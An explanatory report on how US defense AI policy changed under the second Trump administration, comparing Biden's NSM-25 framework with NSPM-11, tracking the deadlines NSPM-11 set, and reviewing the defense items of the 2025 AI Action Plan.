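# US defense AI policy under the second Trump administration

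## How US military AI policy is made, and what was in force in January 2025

US defense AI policy is the body of laws, presidential orders, Pentagon rules and contract terms that governs how the American military buys, tests and uses artificial intelligence (AI). It covers everything from office software to weapons. Maven, a project the Defense Department began in 2017, detects and identifies objects in imagery and video so that analysts can find them in near real time. Other systems recognize targets or work as software agents. The department had reported 378 uses of AI by February 2026, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal agencies for Congress.

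Donald Trump began his second term on January 20, 2025. Earlier administrations, his own first one included, had made most of the military's AI rules by signing documents, without new legislation. What he could change, and how fast, depended on the kind of document. (A September 2025 executive order gave the Defense Department the secondary title "Department of War," so many later documents carry that name.)

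### From statute to contract clause

Congress makes the most durable rules. It sets defense policy each year in the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), and only a later act of Congress can repeal what it enacts. Changes usually wait for the next annual bill, and they need either the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses to override a veto. The president also cannot use an executive order to spend more than Congress has appropriated.

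By January 2025, Congress had mostly limited itself to asking for information about autonomous weapons. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, a briefing for legislators, describes two such laws, neither of which gives Congress a veto. Section 251 of the 2024 NDAA requires the defense secretary to notify the defense committees within 30 days of any change to Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapon systems, and explain why it was made. Section 1066 of the 2025 NDAA requires a yearly report, through 2029, on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons.

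Presidents act through executive orders and memoranda. The Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders: Issuance, Modification, and Revocation* explains that both have the force of law if they rest on proper authority. A president may amend or revoke any earlier order, including a predecessor's, according to its *Executive Orders: An Introduction*, and the change can take effect on signature. Drafting a new one takes longer because agencies argue over the text. President Joe Biden gave his staff 270 days to propose a memorandum on military and intelligence AI. Trump later undid the resulting memorandum "and associated guidance" in one sentence of the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026).

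A Pentagon directive is standing policy for the whole department. The secretary or deputy secretary signs it, normally after the military services and staff offices have commented on drafts, which can take many months. The department issued Directive 3000.09 in 2012 and did not overhaul it until January 2023. A president can speed up the process by setting a deadline, as Trump did in NSPM-11 when he gave the secretary 90 days to issue an update.

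A defense secretary who wants to act quickly can sign a memorandum instead. It can take effect the same day, and the next secretary can replace it just as quickly. The Pentagon adopted its ethical principles for AI by memorandum in 2020, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued his AI strategy the same way in January 2026.

Each contract binds only one supplier. Pentagon buyers can add a clause to a new contract as soon as the company accepts it. Changing an existing contract ordinarily requires both sides' agreement, though the government can end a contract for its own convenience if talks fail. Contract terms matter more than usual in AI because developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, set their own usage policies on what customers may do. In NSPM-11, the White House required national security agencies to ensure, "through contractual clauses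 or other means," that no company can disable an AI system on which troops depend, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval.

Rewriting the standard terms for every federal contract is much slower. Biden tried to start that process in his *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (NSM-25, 2024). He gave a working group 210 days, until May 22, 2025, to send recommendations to the council in charge of the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the government's common purchasing rulebook. The council was then required only to consider proposing amendments.

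### The offices

The central AI office, the Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO), leads AI policy across the department and gives the services guidance and training. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, the deputy secretary established it in December 2021. In January 2025 its chief still reported directly to the deputy secretary, but Hegseth's Pentagon later moved and renamed the office. The under secretary for research and engineering is the Pentagon's chief technology officer and oversees military research and prototypes.

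The Defense Innovation Unit, which the Pentagon opened in Silicon Valley in 2015, looks for commercial technology the military can use and buys it through agreements that are faster than ordinary procurement. The Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) independently judges whether weapons work in realistic conditions. Congress created DOT&E by statute in 1983, so a defense secretary cannot abolish it. The central AI office had less protection from reorganization because a deputy secretary created it.

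### The ethical principles and the Responsible AI pathway

The oldest general rules on military AI that Trump inherited came from his own first term. In 2019 a panel of outside advisers recommended five principles, setting out its reasoning in the Defense Innovation Board's *DIB AI Principles supporting document*. The defense secretary at the time, Mark Esper, adopted them by memorandum in February 2020. The Chief Digital & Artificial Intelligence Office's *A Closer Look* gives their wording. AI must be:

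- *Responsible*: personnel exercise appropriate judgment and care, and remain answerable for the AI they develop and use.
- *Equitable*: the department takes deliberate steps to minimize unintended bias.
- *Traceable*: the relevant staff understand the technology, and its data sources, design and documentation are open to audit.
- *Reliable*: each system has explicit, well-defined uses, and testing covers those uses throughout its life.
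- *Governable*: people can detect unintended behavior and switch the system off.

These broad commitments set no error rates or deadlines, and "appropriate" judgment leaves a commander wide discretion. The Pentagon spent the next two years turning them into a program called Responsible AI. In May 2021 Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks reaffirmed the principles and named six areas of work: governance, warfighter trust, the product and acquisition life cycle, the validation of requirements, the wider AI ecosystem and the workforce. She signed the implementation plan in June 2022, according to the Chief Digital & Artificial Intelligence Office's *Department's Responsible Artificial Intelligence Strategy and Implementation Pathway Maps the Journey* (2022).

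The pathway divided the work into 64 lines of effort, each assigned to a responsible office. The central AI office supplied guidance and policy, while the services and defense agencies carried out the work and had to find the people and resources for it. One of the first tasks they completed, officials told GAO, was to appoint or hire Responsible AI leads. The Pentagon argued that this approach would speed up adoption, because troops hesitate to use systems they do not trust and would take up tested, understandable ones sooner.

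### Executive Order 14110 and NSM-25

Biden signed Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, on October 30, 2023. Most of it concerned civilian AI. Biden used the Defense Production Act, a law on industrial supply for national defense, to direct the Commerce Department to collect reports from companies training very large models. The companies had to report their training plans, how they protected model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model), and the results of their safety tests. The requirement initially applied to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, or more than 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data.

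The Pentagon was given 180 days to complete a pilot project using AI to find and fix vulnerabilities in national security software, and 120 days to commission a National Academies study of AI and biosecurity.

Biden also told the Office of Management and Budget, the White House budget office, to write rules for the government's own use of AI. He exempted national security systems, a legal category that covers computer systems for intelligence, command and control, and weapons, but not routine applications such as payroll. He ordered a separate memorandum for the exempt systems, and this became NSM-25. The Pentagon's personnel databases and targeting systems could therefore fall under different rules.

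President Biden signed National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25) on October 24, 2024. *The Biden Administration's National Security Memorandum on AI Explained*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, called the nearly 40-page document by far the most comprehensive statement of its kind to that point. Much of it promoted the government's use of AI. The White House warned that the country risked losing ground to strategic competitors unless it moved with "responsible speed," and asked for quicker purchasing, easier entry for companies with little contracting experience, and more sharing of AI between agencies. The memorandum also gave the National Security Agency 120 days to develop rapid classified tests of how far models could help with cyberattacks, and told a civilian institute in the Commerce Department to seek voluntary tests of at least two frontier models before their release.

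Each agency using AI in national security systems had to have a Chief AI Officer, a governance board of senior officials and an annual inventory of its riskier uses. The Pentagon and other departments had 180 days to issue or update their own guidance, which put the deadline at April 22, 2025, after Biden had left office.

### The framework's prohibited and high-impact uses

The detailed rules stood in a companion document of the same date, the White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024). It applied to new and existing AI in national security systems and barred agencies from using AI with the intent or purpose to:

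- profile, target or track people solely because they exercised their legal rights, such as free speech or assembly;
- unlawfully suppress free speech or access to a lawyer;
- unlawfully disadvantage people because of ethnicity, sex, religion, disability or similar traits;
- infer someone's emotional state without a lawful and justified reason, such as supporting the health of consenting staff;
- infer religion, race, sexual orientation or political identity from biometric data alone;
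- estimate civilian casualties before a strike without rigorous testing and oversight by trained staff;
- make the final decision on a person's immigration classification or entry;
- circulate intelligence reports based solely on AI output without warning the reader;
- remove human beings from actions critical to a president's decision to begin or end the use of nuclear weapons.

Several of these were more conditions on use than bans. The military could use AI to estimate how many civilians a strike would kill if it had tested the system and a trained person took responsibility for the estimate. The clauses on speech and discrimination applied only to conduct that was already unlawful.

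The framework allowed the next tier, "high-impact" AI, after certain checks. A use was high-impact if the AI's output served as a principal basis for a decision that could create significant risks to safety, rights, national security or international norms. The framework presumed that certain uses met this test, including tracking people in real time by biometrics alone for military or police action, labeling someone a suspected terrorist or insider threat, handling sensitive nuclear, chemical or biological materials, running malicious software that could rewrite itself or spread without human oversight, and relying on AI as the sole means of producing finished intelligence. AI used for hiring, promotion or medical diagnosis of government personnel fell into a separate category, which required the same checks plus further duties, such as telling people when AI had informed an adverse decision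 about them.

Agencies had to begin following twelve practices for high-impact uses within 180 days. For a model that flags people as suspected terrorists, for example, an agency would have had to first write an assessment of the model's purpose, benefits and possible failures, and show why it suited the task better than the alternatives. The agency would also have had to examine the quality of the data and, if the developer kept the training data private, obtain an adequate description of it. If the benefits did not "meaningfully outweigh" the remaining risks, the agency should not use the model.

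Next the agency would test the model in a realistic setting and, where practicable, have reviewers outside the development team evaluate it. It would check the model for unlawful discrimination and harmful bias, train operators, guard against operators relying too heavily on the model, and name the people accountable for decisions. Staff needed a protected way to report problems. After deployment, the agency had to keep monitoring the model, deal with new risks and send the most serious cases to senior leaders.

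A Chief AI Officer could waive one or more of the checks for a particular system for up to a year, and could renew the waiver. The officer had to find in writing that compliance would increase risks to safety or rights, unacceptably impede critical operations or gravely damage national security. The officer had to report each waiver to the department head and the president's national security adviser within three days, and the Pentagon had to publish a yearly count. No similar waiver existed for the prohibited uses. The Chief AI Officer was also responsible for promoting AI in the agency, and so had competing responsibilities.

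For AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, the White House deferred to Directive 3000.09.

Trump later complained in NSPM-11 that previous administrations had "imposed undue bureaucracy" on military AI. The framework's twelve practices for each high-impact use would have meant paperwork, but agencies had until April 22, 2025 to start following them, so the practices can explain little of any delay before Trump took office.

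### What a signature could undo

A new president or defense secretary acting alone could change much of this structure, but not the parts set by statute. Statutes established DOT&E and required notice to Congress about Directive 3000.09 and reports on autonomous weapons. The Constitution, other statutes and the law of armed conflict would also still bind the military if Biden's documents were revoked. An agency that used AI to discriminate unlawfully would break the law with or without the framework, but no comparable statute supported the limits on inferring people's emotions.

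Executive Order 14110, NSM-25 and the framework all rested on the president's authority, so a new president could replace them. They bound officials while in force, but the White House had stated in the framework that it created no right anyone could enforce in court. An outsider who believed the Pentagon had skipped a required test could not sue on that basis. The framework's instruction that military AI follow the 2023 Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, a nonbinding international pledge, was equally open to replacement and unenforceable in court. Changes to the framework were supposed to go through a committee of deputy agency heads, but that procedure came from another Biden memorandum, which a new president could also replace.

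A new defense secretary could withdraw the Pentagon's AI ethical principles and Responsible AI pathway by memorandum. The secretary could also revise Directive 3000.09, but had to inform Congress within 30 days.

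## Presidential directives: from revoking Biden's order to a new national security memorandum

President Trump revoked Biden's Executive Order 14110 on AI on January 20, 2025, the day he returned to office. Three days later he signed Executive Order 14179, which told officials to review what agencies had done under Biden's order and to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with a new policy of American "dominance" in AI. He also asked for an AI action plan, which the White House released in July 2025. *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026), in *Arms Control Today*, describes Executive Order 14179 as an instruction to end all of Biden's measures regulating advanced AI models, which is a little stronger than the order's wording.

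The revocation mattered most to AI companies, because it ended the requirement that the Commerce Department collect reports on their largest models. It affected the Pentagon much less, because the department's deadlines for commissioning a biosecurity study (February 2024) and completing a pilot project on software vulnerabilities (April 2024) had passed months before Trump took office. The department's ethical principles, its Responsible AI pathway and Directive 3000.09 did not depend on Biden's order.

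### Sixteen months under Biden's memorandum

NSM-25, the White House's *National Security Memorandum on AI* (2024), also stayed in force after Executive Order 14110 was revoked, because it was a separate presidential document. According to its opening, Biden issued it to carry out section 4.8 of the order, and it borrowed the order's definitions of basic terms. The review under Executive Order 14179 could have led to its early end, but Trump left it formally in force until June 5, 2026.

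Several of its deadlines fell in those sixteen months. Departments had to issue the guidance in April 2025, send the president a detailed report by July 21, and submit a joint report by October 24 on how well their AI systems worked together. The White House had asked them to publish the guidance where feasible, but the two reports could stay inside the government. The national security adviser who was supposed to receive the reports now worked for a president who had revoked the underlying order, and it is hard to know how seriously officials took the requirements.

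The civilian rules changed sooner, in April 2025, when the White House budget office issued M-25-21, which replaced M-24-10, Biden's guidance on ordinary federal AI. The new guidance excludes national security systems, so the Pentagon's routine office software moved to Trump's rules while its intelligence tools stayed under Biden's.

After the change, the framework still relied on M-24-10, which was no longer in force. It classified certain uses listed in an appendix to that guidance as high-impact, for instance when they affected people in the United States.

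M-25-21 departed less from Biden's policy than the revocation might suggest. The budget office kept a category of high-impact uses and still required agencies to test them and assess their effects before deployment. Trump later named this civilian document as a model for the military's rules.

### The June 2 order on frontier models

Trump issued two more directives on AI within four days in June 2026. Klare traces them partly to a dispute with Anthropic over limits on military use of its Claude models, and partly to the abilities of one of those models, Claude Mythos. Anthropic had revealed that Mythos was highly proficient at finding flaws in existing computer code, a skill that attackers could use to break into sensitive systems. Other companies, including some in China, either had similar models or soon would.

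The June 2 executive order dealt mainly with this cyber risk. Trump authorized the National Security Agency (NSA), the Pentagon's code-breaking and cybersecurity agency, to decide when a model is advanced enough to count as a "covered frontier model." The NSA was also to set up a voluntary process for developers to submit such models before public release, so they could fix any flaws the government found. FEDagent's *President Trump Orders National Security Agencies to Accelerate AI Adoption* quotes the order as seeking access "up to 30 days" before developers release a model to "other trusted partners." Trump also called for a clearinghouse where agencies and companies would jointly find and fix serious software vulnerabilities.

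The order gave an agency inside the Defense Department an early look at models the military might buy or have to defend against. Under NSM-25, a civilian institute had been the main contact for voluntary testing. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* that by late August a top official was saying the NSA wanted access to "all" AI models. The NSA's deputy director did not say which companies were taking part.

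Early access to a model is separate from permission to use it. NSPM-11, issued on June 5, set the rules for using AI in military and intelligence systems.

### The four pillars of NSPM-11

NSPM-11 is six pages long, compared with nearly 40 for NSM-25. NSPM-11 applies to the "national security enterprise," meaning the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and any other agency with a national security role, and is organized around four pillars.

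*Adoption* requires agencies to identify missions where AI would help, remove unnecessary barriers, and make the most advanced frontier models broadly available to their staff "without delay." A later section states the aim, which is to close the gap between the models available to the public and those available to national security workers.

*Adaptation* tells agencies to start from commercial or open-source AI and to draw on large and small suppliers. They may customize a product or build their own where security or the mission rules out a commercial one. Whatever they build should be available to other agencies where possible.

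*Assurance* covers both technical quality and control over suppliers. Agencies must test all the AI they adopt and ensure that it is designed to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and that it operates within the law and government policy. They must also ensure that no company or adversary can shut it off or change it without the government's knowledge.

*Accountability* contains the memorandum's only limits on what the government may do with AI. Agencies may not develop or use AI to censor free speech, embed ideological bias, or conduct "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance ..." Commanders and agency heads remain responsible for meeting these obligations.

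The White House defined the four technical qualities but did not attach numbers to them. A reliable system performs as required, without failure, under given conditions. A robust system maintains its performance in varied circumstances, including some outside its intended operating conditions. Steerability is the ability to "shape the internal behavior of a system" so that it pursues given objectives. Controllability is the ability to monitor how a system works and what it produces, and to take corrective action. For example, a model trained only on images without fog would be robust if it still recognized vehicles in fog. It would be controllable if its operators could see that it had begun to mislabel ambulances and could correct it or take it out of service.

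Controllability is close to the "governable" principle that the Pentagon adopted in 2020, although the older principle specifically required people to be able to switch a system off. Steerability is less clear because the White House did not say whose objectives count. Developers already steer their models during training, for example by teaching them to refuse some requests, and a military customer may want different behavior. *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* (Nguyen and Horowitz), published by the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, contains separate essays on the memorandum. In his essay, Vinh Nguyen, who was the NSA's first chief responsible AI officer, takes "steerability" to mean that a system follows the commander's intent. His reading is plausible, but the memorandum's definition would also fit a model that its developer had steered.

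The White House also told agencies to prioritize research into these four qualities. It evidently considered them unsolved problems, even though it required every system the agencies adopt to have them.

### The rules for vendors

The White House's ban on outside interference prohibits companies from even having "the capability" to disable or secretly change a system that troops depend on, but it allows agencies to meet that standard with contract clauses.

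Contract clauses alone may not guarantee continued access to a model. If it runs on its developer's own servers, the developer can withdraw it or replace it with a new version at any time, even if the contract forbids this. Removing that ability would require further measures, such as running a copy of the model on machines the government controls. The White House left agencies to decide how far to go, and the outcome will depend largely on the terms they write into individual contracts.

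It enforces the rule by requiring the defense secretary, the director of national intelligence and other agency heads to order, as far as the law permits, the termination of contracts with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the four pillars. The requirement also covers subcontracts, so a company could lose work it does through another supplier. Agencies may terminate for convenience, which requires no fault by the company, or for default, which requires a failure to perform.

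Breaking Defense's *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle* describes the target as any company that tries to restrict how the government uses its AI. That was probably the purpose. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who founded Project Maven, told the outlet there was "no other interpretation" than the Anthropic dispute. But the text does not mention usage policies or define "pattern of conduct." A developer that offered a model with published limits and never interfered with it afterward could argue that it had respected the ban on disabling systems. Because the penalty covers all four pillars, officials could also invoke it against a company whose models they considered ideologically biased. The White House did not say how many incidents make a pattern, or whether a company may answer the charge before it loses its contracts.

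Agency heads may set up a process for exceptions of up to one year where they need a company for national security. The examples given are operational imperatives, testing, sharing threat intelligence and other mission-critical uses, with measures to limit the risk. The agency head must report each exception in writing to the president's science and national security advisers within 30 days, and may not delegate the task. Breaking Defense noted in June that the NSA was using Claude Mythos, a likely candidate for an exception.

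Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law specialist at George Washington University, told Breaking Defense that the administration would have to carry out its policy contract by contract. She was waiting to see what the termination rule "looks like in a clause." The law firm Crowell & Moring similarly told its clients that it expected officials to turn all four pillars into contract requirements, in *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026).

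### NSM-25 and NSPM-11 compared

When Trump rescinded NSM-25 and its associated guidance, he also ended the framework of prohibited and high-impact uses. The table compares Biden's two documents with the public text of NSPM-11.

| | NSM-25 and its framework (2024) | NSPM-11 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited uses | Nine listed uses. Department heads could add more and had to keep public lists of their additions, with classified annexes if needed. | No detailed list. Bars censorship, embedded ideological bias, and unauthorized or unlawful surveillance. |
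| Risk checks | Twelve practices for high-impact uses, including a written impact assessment and realistic testing. No use unless benefits meaningfully outweigh risks. | Testing and security measures for all AI. No required impact assessment or weighing of benefits against risks. Leaves details to later policy. |
| Reporting | Yearly inventory of high-impact uses, public count of waivers, and annual progress reports to the president for at least five years. | Written notice of each vendor exception within 30 days. Leaves other reporting to later policy. |
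| Human oversight | Named accountable people, trained operators, safeguards against over-reliance, and a human role in nuclear decisions. | Responsibility stays with commanders and agency heads. Staff need training, and systems must allow monitoring and correction. No nuclear clause. |
| Civil liberties | Checks for bias, a role for privacy and civil liberties officials, and protected ways to report misuse. | Compliance with the Constitution and privacy law. No bias checks or dedicated officials. |
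| Vendors | Faster purchasing, easier entry for new companies, and measures of safety and security. | Several suppliers, no power to disable or secretly alter systems, and termination for contrary conduct. |

Until June 5, 2026, the framework barred military units from using software to judge, for example, a detainee's emotional state from video unless they had a lawful and justified reason. NSPM-11 does not mention the practice. Other laws or Pentagon rules might still restrict it, but the president's own prohibition was gone. The clause on nuclear weapons was also gone, unless the White House restored it in the classified annex it promised.

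Under Biden, officials needed a waiver to skip a safety check on a particular AI system, whereas Trump's exceptions let an agency keep working with a company it would otherwise have to drop. Biden's officials had to reassess a waiver if the system's circumstances changed. Biden also required a public count of waivers, but Trump's exceptions have no equivalent requirement.

NSPM-11 also says much less about international rules than Biden's NSM-25, which devoted a section to building them. It does not mention the 2023 political declaration that Biden's framework had told the military to follow. It directs the State Department to work with allies mainly by sharing intelligence on foreign AI that poses a threat.

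Other parts barely changed. Biden had also wanted military AI to operate within "a responsible human chain of command and control." Both presidents required agencies to review their AI guidance every year. Trump's testing requirement is broader, covering all AI that the agencies adopt, while Biden's mandatory checks applied only to high-impact uses and those affecting federal personnel.

### What became of the deadlines

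Because NSPM-11 set few detailed rules itself, its effect depends heavily on documents that agencies were supposed to produce within 90 or 120 days.

| Due in 2026 | Task | Officials in charge |
|---|---|---|
| September 3 | Update Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons | Defense secretary |
| September 3 | Issue a governance policy for AI in national security systems | Committee on National Security Systems; budget director |
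| September 3 | Issue a classified annex | Not named |
| September 3 | Plan secure computing facilities and an AI test range | President's science adviser; budget director |
| October 3 | Revise purchasing to bring in advanced models from several vendors | Defense secretary; intelligence agencies |
| October 3 | Form partnerships with AI companies to protect their technology | Defense and energy secretaries; intelligence director; NSA |
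| October 3 | Start shared exchanges of data and models | Same officials |
| October 3 | Begin setting up a reserve of outside AI experts | Director of the federal personnel office |
| October 3 | Create an AI training curriculum | Defense secretary; intelligence director |
| October 3 | Write a joint strategy for AI risk and baseline security | Defense secretary; intelligence director; NSA |
| October 3 | Submit standard methods for testing AI | Defense secretary, through the NSA; intelligence director |

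The governance policy is the most important of these because it was meant to replace Biden's framework. The White House said it must include implementation and reporting requirements and should match the civilian rules, such as M-25-21, "to the extent appropriate." Following M-25-21 closely would bring back pre-deployment testing and impact assessments for high-impact uses, but if the policy treated most of those rules as unsuitable for military systems, commanders could have little guidance beyond the general language of the four pillars.

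As of early December 2026, three months after the deadline, the policy does not appear to have been published. Officials may still have met the deadline, because the White House never ordered them to make the policy public. Biden had required his framework to be public.

A week after signing NSPM-11, Trump re-established the committee responsible for the AI policy in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12* (2026), which concerns the cybersecurity of national security systems. A member of the National Security Council staff chairs the committee, which includes the chief information officers of the Pentagon, the intelligence community and the federal government, and a representative of the NSA. By September 10 the committee had to rewrite its operating procedures, set priorities for the coming year and review all its existing policies, while working on the AI policy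 in the same three months. Its members' expertise and its stated objectives are in cybersecurity. The attorney general may recommend an adviser, but no seat is reserved for a privacy or civil liberties official.

The committee's secretariat must keep its guidance on a portal for the people who own and operate these systems, including on classified networks. Officials could therefore have received an AI policy that outsiders cannot see.

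A delay in the new guidance would also delay updates to the Pentagon's other AI policies, which the defense secretary must make after the guidance comes out, with no separate deadline under NSPM-11. Until then, existing department rules such as the ethical principles stay in force unless the secretary changes them. It is less clear what happened to any guidance the Pentagon had written specifically to carry out NSM-25, since Trump did not say whether "associated guidance" included it.

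For most of the other tasks, there is no clear public evidence either way. Outsiders cannot check a classified annex, and officials could meet some of the remaining deadlines just by starting work. The personnel office, for example, only had to "initiate efforts" toward the expert reserve. Agencies had to send the testing methods and the joint security strategy to White House officials for review before any publication, so they could have finished both on time without releasing anything by December.

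### Was NSPM-11 a break with Biden?

The White House presented the memorandum as a remedy for problems with NSM-25. Its accompanying fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI*, says that NSM-25 burdened AI adoption with "ideological mandates" and fostered "dangerous single-vendor dependencies."

The first charge has some basis in the text. Biden's framework told Chief AI Officers to promote "equity and inclusion" in their agencies' AI governance, and asked agencies to look for harmful bias. But most of its requirements covered matters such as testing, data quality and operator training, which the new administration also says it wants.

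The charge about vendors is weaker, because in NSM-25 the White House had asked for simpler purchasing so that the government would have "access to a wide range of AI systems" in a competitive market. Claude was the first commercial language model authorized for classified networks, so dependence on one company was a real problem, but Biden had not ordered it. According to the fact sheet, the Pentagon announced agreements with eight leading AI companies in May 2026 to put their systems on classified networks. NSM-25 was still formally in force then, so it had not prevented the Pentagon from finding more suppliers.

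In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), EPIC, a privacy advocacy group in Washington, objects that Trump promised to respect civil liberties without telling agencies how, and that NSPM-11 "provides no such framework" to replace Biden's. This is accurate, but it omits the memorandum's order to write a governance policy within 90 days, which could have answered much of the complaint. No such policy was public by December, so the criticism has held up better than it might have.

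EPIC also objected to a phrase about the privacy and civil liberties of "American citizens," because U.S. constitutional and privacy protections also cover many noncitizens. The ban on unlawful surveillance is not limited to citizens, and a president cannot remove anyone's constitutional rights with a memorandum. Still, officials who read the phrase literally might take less care with noncitizens.

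Two people with long experience of Pentagon AI policy saw much less change. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official who helped write the Biden-era policies, found "more continuity than change" in NSPM-11 and welcomed its emphasis on human responsibility. Shanahan told Breaking Defense that he did not see "a dramatic break" and that the memorandum emphasized the right things about testing and control. Both are persuasive about the principles, most of which Biden's staff could have written. Their argument is weaker on the framework's specific prohibitions and checks, which NSPM-11 did not carry over. Horowitz also questioned whether anyone would trust this White House to carry out a responsible AI policy when it had shown so little regard for limits on its own power.

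Klare went further and saw a turn toward caution. He pointed to the ban on unlawful surveillance, the requirement for rigorous testing and the new review of frontier models, none of which had appeared in the administration's earlier directives. His reading is fair when compared with Executive Order 14179, which mostly removed rules, but harder to defend over the longer record, because Biden had required testing in far more detail. *Speed Over Caution* (2026), from the online military publication *Small Wars Journal*, starts from Biden's policy and describes the opposite shift, from putting governance first to putting speed first.

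Nguyen accepted the administration's claim that speed and safeguards could go together, and thought the standard it set for AI systems was precise. But he argued that the White House had not settled who decides what counts as lawful use, which could in principle be the AI company, the executive branch, the courts or Congress. A ban on unlawful surveillance does little to restrain an administration that interprets the law generously. Nguyen wanted Congress to decide by writing the surveillance ban and the testing requirements into defense and intelligence legislation, along with money for independent evaluation. Democratic Senator Elizabeth Warren wanted hearings on whether the rush to adopt AI was leaving Americans exposed, according to The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster, protect models from China*.

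## The defense provisions of the 2025 AI Action Plan

On July 23, 2025, the White House published America's AI Action Plan. The 28-page plan covered the whole economy, from power lines to school lessons, and included a short passage on the military. It suggested several of the tasks that appeared in NSPM-11 almost a year later.

### Recommendations without deadlines or money

The plan consists of "recommended policy actions" for federal agencies. AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), an entry in a database of AI policies, reproduces the text and labels it "enacted," but Congress never voted on the plan and Trump did not issue it as an order, so agencies are not legally required to follow the recommendations. None of the defense items came with a deadline or a budget.

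On the day the plan came out, Trump signed executive orders on AI exports, data center permits, and "woke AI" in government purchasing, but none on the plan's defense recommendations. The president's Office of Science and Technology Policy oversees the plan's implementation, according to the House Science Committee's *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026), a briefing paper for a January hearing. That office can coordinate agencies, but it does not control the Pentagon's budget. The recommendations can still sway officials who want to follow the president's wishes, and Hegseth cited the plan in his AI strategy memorandum.

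Breaking Defense's *How the Pentagon plays into Trump's sprawling artificial intelligence 'Action Plan'* counted about 19 recommendations that named the Defense Department. Five concerned the department's internal workings, and the rest called for it to lead or help other agencies. The White House did not say which part of the Pentagon should act on the five. DefenseScoop's *Trump eyes new Pentagon-led 'proving ground' in much-anticipated AI action plan* (2025) pointed out that the plan never mentioned the Chief Digital and AI Office.

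The Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) is the fullest public audit of the plan. It found that by August 27, 2026, agencies had completed seven of the plan's 103 recommendations, partly carried out 54 and were still working on nine. It could not verify the other 33 from public records. The audit gives no separate status for the five internal Pentagon items, so the evidence on those comes mostly from testimony, legislation and news reports. That evidence may become harder to find. Vincent's *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (2026) reports that in November 2026 experts were urging the Pentagon to publish more about its newly renamed AI office, as the office had done under its old name.

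### Skills and military colleges

The White House wanted the Pentagon to identify the AI skills its workforce needed and then build training programs to supply them. In May, the department's AI chief, Cameron Stanley (2026), told a House subcommittee in his *Written Statement for the Record* that GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's official platform for frontier models, had more than 1.2 million users and that over 30,000 people had received training through it. That is about one trained person for every 40 users, although some of the others may have taken courses elsewhere. Stanley did not mention an inventory of skills, which was supposed to come first.

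Congress took up a small part of this in the NDAA for fiscal year 2026. Section 1515 requires the Pentagon to cover AI in its cybersecurity training, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). Trump went further in NSPM-11 by ordering a full AI curriculum by October 3, 2026.

The plan also recommended turning the Senior Military Colleges into "hubs of AI research, development, and talent building," with AI courses throughout their majors. These six colleges, which include Texas A&M and The Citadel, each have a corps of cadets. States or private boards run them, so the Pentagon can offer money and instructors but cannot rewrite their degrees. The White House named no office to lead the effort. Soldier Systems (2026) reported that in October 2026 the Naval Academy announced a school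 for AI, information warfare and robotics. That school does not carry out the recommendation, because the academy belongs to the Navy and is not one of the six colleges.

### Automating workflows

The Pentagon was also to classify and evaluate its workflows and list those it most wanted to automate. As Breaking Defense noted, the military uses "workflow" for war planning as well as paperwork. Once the department had successfully automated a workflow, it was to switch permanently to the AI version "as quickly as practicable." The White House did not define success, though an error rate that is tolerable in travel claims could be disastrous in a war plan.

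The Pentagon has more to show for this item than for any other. By May 2026 its staff had used GenAI.mil to deploy more than 60,000 AI agents, programs that carry out tasks for a user. Stanley cited agents that search federal law and others that give guidance on the law of armed conflict. Harper (2026) reported in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users' as Pentagon pushes forward* that the platform had about half a million "power users" by September. Lawrence (2026) reported in *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* that the department began a pilot in October that uses AI to help classify and handle sensitive information.

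These numbers measure activity, not how many tasks the Pentagon has permanently moved to AI or how often the agents make mistakes. Stanley did not mention a priority list.

### The virtual proving ground

The "AI & Autonomous Systems Virtual Proving Ground" was the most novel of the Pentagon items. Defense One (2025) reported that the department already used AI in exercises and experiments but had no continuous virtual environment for testing it. Such a simulator could test a drone's software in thousands of virtual battles, including some with jammed signals or civilians present, before the aircraft flew.

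It was never clear whether the White House meant the plan's virtual proving ground to be software or a physical site. "Virtual" suggests software, but the first step was to work out the facility's "geographic" requirements, which suggests a physical site. Breaking Defense asked the White House which it was and got no immediate answer.

No proving ground of that name appears to have opened by December 2026, but three other projects overlap with it:

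- Section 1534 of the 2026 NDAA created a task force on AI "sandboxes," isolated computing environments for experiments and training. ETO's *AGORA AI governance tracker roundup 4* lists its duties, which include setting common requirements and making existing environments available across the department. A sandbox keeps an experiment away from live networks, but it does not necessarily simulate a battlefield.
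- Ender's Foundry, which Stanley described to Congress, does simulate combat. The central AI office is developing it with the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's agency for high-risk research, to improve how troops and machines work together and to devise new tactics. Stanley did not present it as a place for judging whether a system is safe to field.
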